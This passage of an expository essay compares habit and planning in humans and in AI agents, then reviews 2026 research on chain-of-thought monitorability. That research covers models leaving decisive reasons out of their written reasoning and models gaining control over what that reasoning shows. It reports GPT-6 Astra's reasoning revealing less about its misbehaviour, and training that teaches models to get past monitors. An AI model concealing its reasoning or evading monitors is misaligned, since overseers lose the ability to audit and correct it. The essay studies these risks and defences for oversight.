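Feher da Silva and Hare (2019), in *Humans are primarily model-based and not model-free learners*, question whether people use cached values in this game as much as earlier studies suggest. When they gave participants more detailed instructions, the participants' choices showed little, if any, model-free influence. An early report, *Model-free or muddled models in the two-stage task?* (2018), describes two versions of the game, one about magic carpets (21 players) and one about spaceships (24 players). Both stories gave players a reason for the rare transitions.

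Feher da Silva and Hare also show that a pure planner can look like a hybrid if it has the wrong model of the game. For example, a player might believe that a symbol will lead wherever it last led. If she chooses left, lands on the blue screen by chance, and wins, she concludes that left leads to blue and that blue is good, so she chooses left again. If she doesn't win, she switches. Her choices exactly match the model-free column of the table, although she plans every move.

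According to Feher da Silva and Hare, many participants misunderstand the game in important ways. The 61% weight on cached values in the 2011 experiment may therefore be too high for people who know how the game works. But misunderstanding may not explain all of the model-free influence, because Morris and Cushman still found some after they also used a spaceship story, explained the transitions and gave participants 25 practice rounds. Their participants played online, so some may have remained confused.

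A robot that keeps taking a blocked road may likewise be planning with a map that shows the road as open, rather than acting out of habit. New data about the road would correct the map but might not change a habit.

### How far the comparison with machines goes

MuZero's policy prior is something like a habit that its search has trained, much as Daw and colleagues suggest that a planner may train the brain's model-free system. But the prior only guides the search, so its influence shrinks as the search goes on, whereas cached values in the weighted rule keep their share of control however long a person thinks.

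The earlier tree-search formula can show the difference if the constant c is 1 and the priors are 0.9 for right and 0.1 for left. Each simulation returns the planned value above, 0.62 for left and 0.38 for right. If an untried action counts as 0 and the search starts with right, it will try right 30 times before it tries left. After 50 simulations, the search has tried right 30 times and left 20 times, so an agent that takes the most-tried action goes right. After 800 simulations, the search has tried left about 700 times and the agent goes left, whereas a person with w at 0.39 would still prefer right after any amount of thought.

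An engineer can also measure the influence of habit much more easily in a machine. Psychologists need hundreds of choices to estimate w and have to assume a particular model of how people learn. With MuZero, an engineer can record the prior, the search values and the visit counts for every decision. She can also rerun the decision with equal priors and see whether the action changes.

The theories of arbitration apply less well to MuZero, because it runs a set number of simulations whether or not its prior is reliable. The theories would be more relevant to an agent that can choose between planning and acting from habit, such as the one LeCun proposes.

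Overseers would also need to audit the rule that chooses between planning and habit. Suppose the delivery robot follows whichever system has made smaller errors recently. After months of paid deliveries, its cached value of 10 has been right on every trip, while its world model has been wrong about several road closures. Then a customer cancels. The planner correctly calculates that the trip is now worth 0, but the habit system has made smaller errors, so the robot sets out anyway. An overseer who saw only the plan would expect the robot to stay at the depot.

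## Observations of current language-model agents

Many of today's leading agents are language models that act by writing text, including commands to software tools. Suppose the delivery company uses one as its dispatcher. When a customer cancels, the agent might write that a trip to Mill Lane would now earn nothing, that skipping it would get the robot to Park Street ten minutes sooner, and that it will change the route, then call a tool to do so. Its text contains options, predicted consequences and a choice, even though it may have been built without a planner or a separate world model.

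### A policy that writes out forecasts

A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of writing. According to *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026), developers commonly turn it into a "reasoning model" by training it on long worked solutions and then applying reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this last stage, the model writes out its reasoning (its chain of thought) and then an answer, and an automatic check of the answer determines the reward. In *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, Raschka (2026) credits OpenAI's o1 with popularizing such models and notes that DeepSeek-R1 followed about four months later with details of a training recipe.

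The reinforcement learning used to train language-model agents is usually model-free, and it makes text that led to a reward more likely. Every word the model writes counts as an action, so the policy produces the prediction "the underpass will be flooded" in the same way it produces a command to turn left.

The agent's written prediction may still be accurate. Its pretraining data included many accounts of events and what followed them, including records of commands and a computer's responses. A model that can continue such a record is working as a world model. A language-model agent therefore has some of a planner's knowledge in the form of a model-free policy. In a given case, it may compare consequences in its text, compare them inside the network as DRC does, or not compare them at all.

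### A written plan beside a search tree

MuZero is built to choose its actions using its search tree. A language model has no such fixed link between plan and action. Its written reasoning becomes part of the input from which the network produces the next word, and training determines how much that reasoning affects the output. The dispatcher could write that the road is worth 7 and the lane past the school 5, then send the robot down the lane, without any fault in its program.

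A supervisor can read the text without a decoder. The dispatcher can write that children will be leaving the school at three, but it can also omit this. It may list three reasons for choosing the lane when a fourth, such as a remark in the customer's message, determined the choice.

Researchers can test for omissions of this kind by supplying the fourth reason themselves. *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, proposes three types of test, called intervention, process and outcome-property evaluations. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) used six of these evaluations on 12 models. In one of its intervention tests, researchers add a hint to a science question, and the monitor must use the model's reasoning to detect the hint's influence, without seeing the final answer. In a process test, the monitor identifies the theorems a model applied. In another test, it predicts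 whether the model will claim to have finished a task for which it lacked information. An overseer could use the first two abilities to audit an agent's reasons and the third to predict its behaviour.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that reading a model's reasoning can be far more effective for catching misbehaviour than watching its actions and outputs alone. One reason may be that some problems are too long for a model to solve without writing down the intermediate steps in some form.

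A model that has to write out its reasoning to complete a task can still leave out why it chose its answer. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) distinguishes several levels of necessity, instead of asking only whether a task needs written reasoning. It also separates why a model gave an answer from which steps it took. For example, a dispatcher agent may have to write out the arithmetic for a route with thirty stops, and so reveal every turn. But its reason for serving one customer first may need only a single step, which it can take without writing anything.

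### Reasoning that stays unwritten

A model may be able to solve a problem without writing out its reasoning even if its predecessor could not. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied how pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and model-generated training data affect a model's capability when it writes no reasoning, and its controllability, or how well it can control what its reasoning text shows. A model that scored highly on both could still write down everything relevant, but an overseer could no longer assume that it had to.

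Models' capability without written reasoning improved with some architectural changes and with lower perplexity in the base model (the model before reinforcement learning). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and if training raises that probability to one in eight, the perplexity falls to 8. Developers try to lower perplexity in pretraining, so their progress also lets a model do more without writing out its reasoning. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence of a strong correlation between lower perplexity and this capability, and asks every leading laboratory to publish its own figures.

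The November study found that reinforcement learning and model-generated data can increase models' control over their chains of thought. This complicates a more reassuring result from March 2026. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* describes more than 13,000 tasks, each combining an ordinary problem with an instruction about the reasoning, such as avoiding certain words or using only lower-case letters. Across 13 models, the share of reasoning texts that followed the instruction ranged from 0.1% to 15.4%. Models often wrote that they were failing to comply but still did not correct the failure.

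An agent that succeeds in keeping a subject out of its reasoning 15.4% of the time would succeed in three separate pieces of reasoning about 0.4% of the time, if the attempts were independent. With a 50% success rate, it would succeed in all three one time in eight, so a moderate rise in controllability could matter a great deal.

In the March tests, further reinforcement learning cut one small open model's controllability by more than a factor of ten. That model was learning mathematics, and the effect may depend on what the training rewards. The tests also measured obedience to a user's instructions, whereas an overseer worries about an agent that hides something for its own purposes. *The First Few Tokens Matter* reports that, across 12 models, the correlation between controllability and what a monitor could detect depended on the instruction and the evaluation used, so a model that can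 write in lower case on request may not be good at concealing a hint.

More direct tests also suggest that models are becoming harder to monitor. The system card for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, reports that the model's reasoning contains less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a report for the UK AI Security Institute, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) find that many of the properties that make frontier models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the team had expected.

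### Training that changes the text

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) recommended that developers consider how their decisions affect a monitor's view of a model's reasoning, because that view may be fragile. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists several ways to lose it. Developers may train a model against a monitor or accidentally let the reasoning affect the grade. A model may reason in its internal activations instead of in words. Even a reward that depends only on the final answer can change the reasoning, because the same network produces both. The paper adds badly specified rewards to this list. If it is right, a faulty reward can both teach an agent the wrong behaviour and make that behaviour harder to detect.

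These pressures affect a search tree less. Training can give MuZero wrong values or a prior that gives good branches too little probability, but it can't make the program omit from the tree a branch that the search examined.

Training can also make written reasoning more useful to a monitor. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an additional stage that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its own output. They use the concept of mutual information. For reasoning C and output Y, this is

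I(C; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | C)

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the output before reading the reasoning and H(Y | C) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Suppose the dispatcher sends the robot out on half of all occasions. The uncertainty is then 1 bit. If someone who has read the reasoning can always predict the decision with 90% confidence, and is right that often, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain and the mutual information is 0.53 bits.

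The team tried this on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, for example because training had compressed it or taught the model to get past a monitor. Monitoring improved in all three. The training also helped monitors predict unsafe responses from models whose reasoning had not been degraded. Because the training uses no monitor, it does not directly teach a model to satisfy one. However, a dispatcher that wrote only "I will send the robot" would make its decision perfectly predictable without giving a reason. High mutual information is therefore better evidence that an overseer can predict an agent than that she can audit it.

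### An agent with a simulator available

If a language-model agent consulted an explicit world model, the overseer would have a log of the actions the agent tried there and the consequences the model predicted. The world model could work in text. For example, a language model can take a description of a web page and a click, and describe the page that would appear next. Some systems search over futures predicted by a language model, and these can combine readable predictions with a program that compares them. An overseer can also use such a model herself, as with the SafePred guardrail.

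In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) tested a looser arrangement in which the agent decides whether to consult the world model. At each step, it chooses an action and whether to take it in the real environment or a simulator. A simulated action does not change the real environment, but its result is added to the agent's record and can influence later choices.

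The nine agents were models that take both images and text. They played Sokoban, crossed a frozen lake without falling in, moved around a three-dimensional scene and controlled a robot arm. For these tasks the simulator was an exact copy of the environment, so unlike the learned world models described so far, it made no errors of its own. Each agent did the tasks once without knowing about the simulator and once with the option of using it:

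| Model | Tasks in which it used the simulator | Success without access | Success with access |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21% | 47% | 48% |
| GPT-5-mini | 61% | 41% | 43% |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 40% | 36% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 27% | 22% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 99.6% | 35% | 27% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 66% | 42% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7% | 20% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 53% | 40% | 34% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 22% | 37% | 33% |

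Only the two GPT-5 models did better on average with the simulator, and their gains were tiny. GPT-5 improved more on some individual games, with its success rate rising from 77% to 89% on the frozen lake and from 6% to 14% in Sokoban. Judging from the published rates, each game appears to have had 64 levels, so the Sokoban gain would be about five levels.

When Qian and colleagues instructed the agents to simulate actions before taking them, average success fell on every task, and it fell further than when using the simulator was optional. They also tested the agents on questions about images, with a video generator as the world model. GPT-5 never used it, and only the two Llama models used it for more than a tenth of the questions. Average accuracy changed by at most about one percentage point.

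The usage rates matter as much as the scores for oversight, because in about four-fifths of its tasks GPT-5 left no simulated consequences for an overseer to inspect. Under the definition used here, GPT-5 was a planning agent with an explicit model in some tasks and a policy without one in the rest, even though its weights were the same in all of them.

### Why accurate forecasts did not help

Qian and colleagues used GPT-4o to help classify the reasons the simulator helped or hurt agents. In the games, simulation sometimes gave an agent a better plan or a better understanding of its position, but more often it did harm. Agents repeated actions, kept replanning without making progress, misread the simulator's output, or lost track of the task. The team groups these failures under three decisions that agents handled badly: what to simulate, how to interpret the results, and when to act on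 them.

Agents also tended to use the simulator to confirm a guess. Suppose the dispatcher wrongly believes that a parcel is too big for the robot's hatch and simulates only a van delivery. The simulation correctly shows the van arriving safely. This doesn't test whether the parcel fits the hatch, but the dispatcher still becomes more confident in its mistake. Qian and colleagues recommend that an agent propose several possibilities, simulate each one and compare the results, much as MuZero's search does.

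Agents succeeded less often when they consulted the simulator more. Qian and colleagues interpret repeated calls as a sign of confusion, but harder levels may also lead to both more calls and more failures. The procedure may have contributed too, because according to the paper, each simulated action uses one of a limited number of steps, leaving the agent fewer in which to act.

These results don't show that explicit forecasts are useless to language models, because all nine models date from 2025 or earlier and nobody had trained them to use this simulator. Qian and colleagues suggest reinforcement learning that rewards well-chosen, varied questions and penalizes asking too many. This might make agents consult a world model more sensibly, but they could still ignore the answer unless a program required them to follow the comparison.

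### Differences besides planning

Llama-4-Maverick used the simulator in almost every task and lost eight percentage points, while GPT-5 used it in a fifth of tasks and gained one. The two models also differ in their training data, reinforcement learning and skill with tools, so these results don't establish that looking ahead made Llama worse.

Comparing each model with itself is safer, but when the agents gained access to the simulator, their instructions also changed to describe it. On the robot-arm task, GPT-4o used the simulator in 13% of cases, and its success rate fell by five percentage points. To account for the whole drop, using the simulator would have had to turn success into failure in nearly four in ten of those cases. The longer instructions, or chance, may explain part of the drop.

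The same difficulty affects the evidence on written reasoning. If GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessors, the cause could be its pretraining, its reinforcement learning or its architecture, which is reportedly "looped", according to draganover. The OpenAI study of November is more informative because it links specific changes to specific effects. But it compares only language models, so it cannot show whether an agent whose program had to act on its forecasts would be easier to oversee than an equally capable one that only writes them down.

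### From a wrong prediction to a wrong action

In the games, the simulator's predictions were right, but the agents used them badly. With a learned world model, the predictions may also be wrong. *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, traces such errors through six stages: observations, memory, prediction, evaluation, action and feedback. In its hypothetical example, a robot approaches a hidden obstacle. If the robot's internal state has lost the obstacle's location, its world model may predict a clear path and its planner may choose it. A delay in carrying out the action may then leave too little time to stop.

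A language-model dispatcher can fail in the same way. Suppose a customer cancels Tuesday's order but keeps Thursday's. The dispatcher reads the message correctly, but when it later shortens its notes, it records only that the customer still wants deliveries. From those notes it predicts that someone will be at the door on Tuesday, judges the trip worthwhile and sends the robot. The robot leaves the parcel on the step and reports a successful delivery, which makes the dispatcher more likely to repeat the mistake.

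A supervisor who checked only the prediction would probably approve it, because it follows sensibly from the notes. To catch the error, she would have to compare the notes with the original message. The company could instead limit what the dispatcher's tools can do, for example by making the route tool reject orders the customer has cancelled. That check works wherever the error began, even if the dispatcher's reasoning is incomplete.

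The supervisor could also use a world model to check the dispatcher's plan. Wang and colleagues point out that the value of this check depends on how independent the evaluator is from the system it evaluates, and on whether its simulations cover the conditions the system will meet. If the dispatcher's own network makes the forecast, an error about the customer can affect both the plan and the check. A separate model that starts from the same shortened notes will also predict that someone will be at the door.
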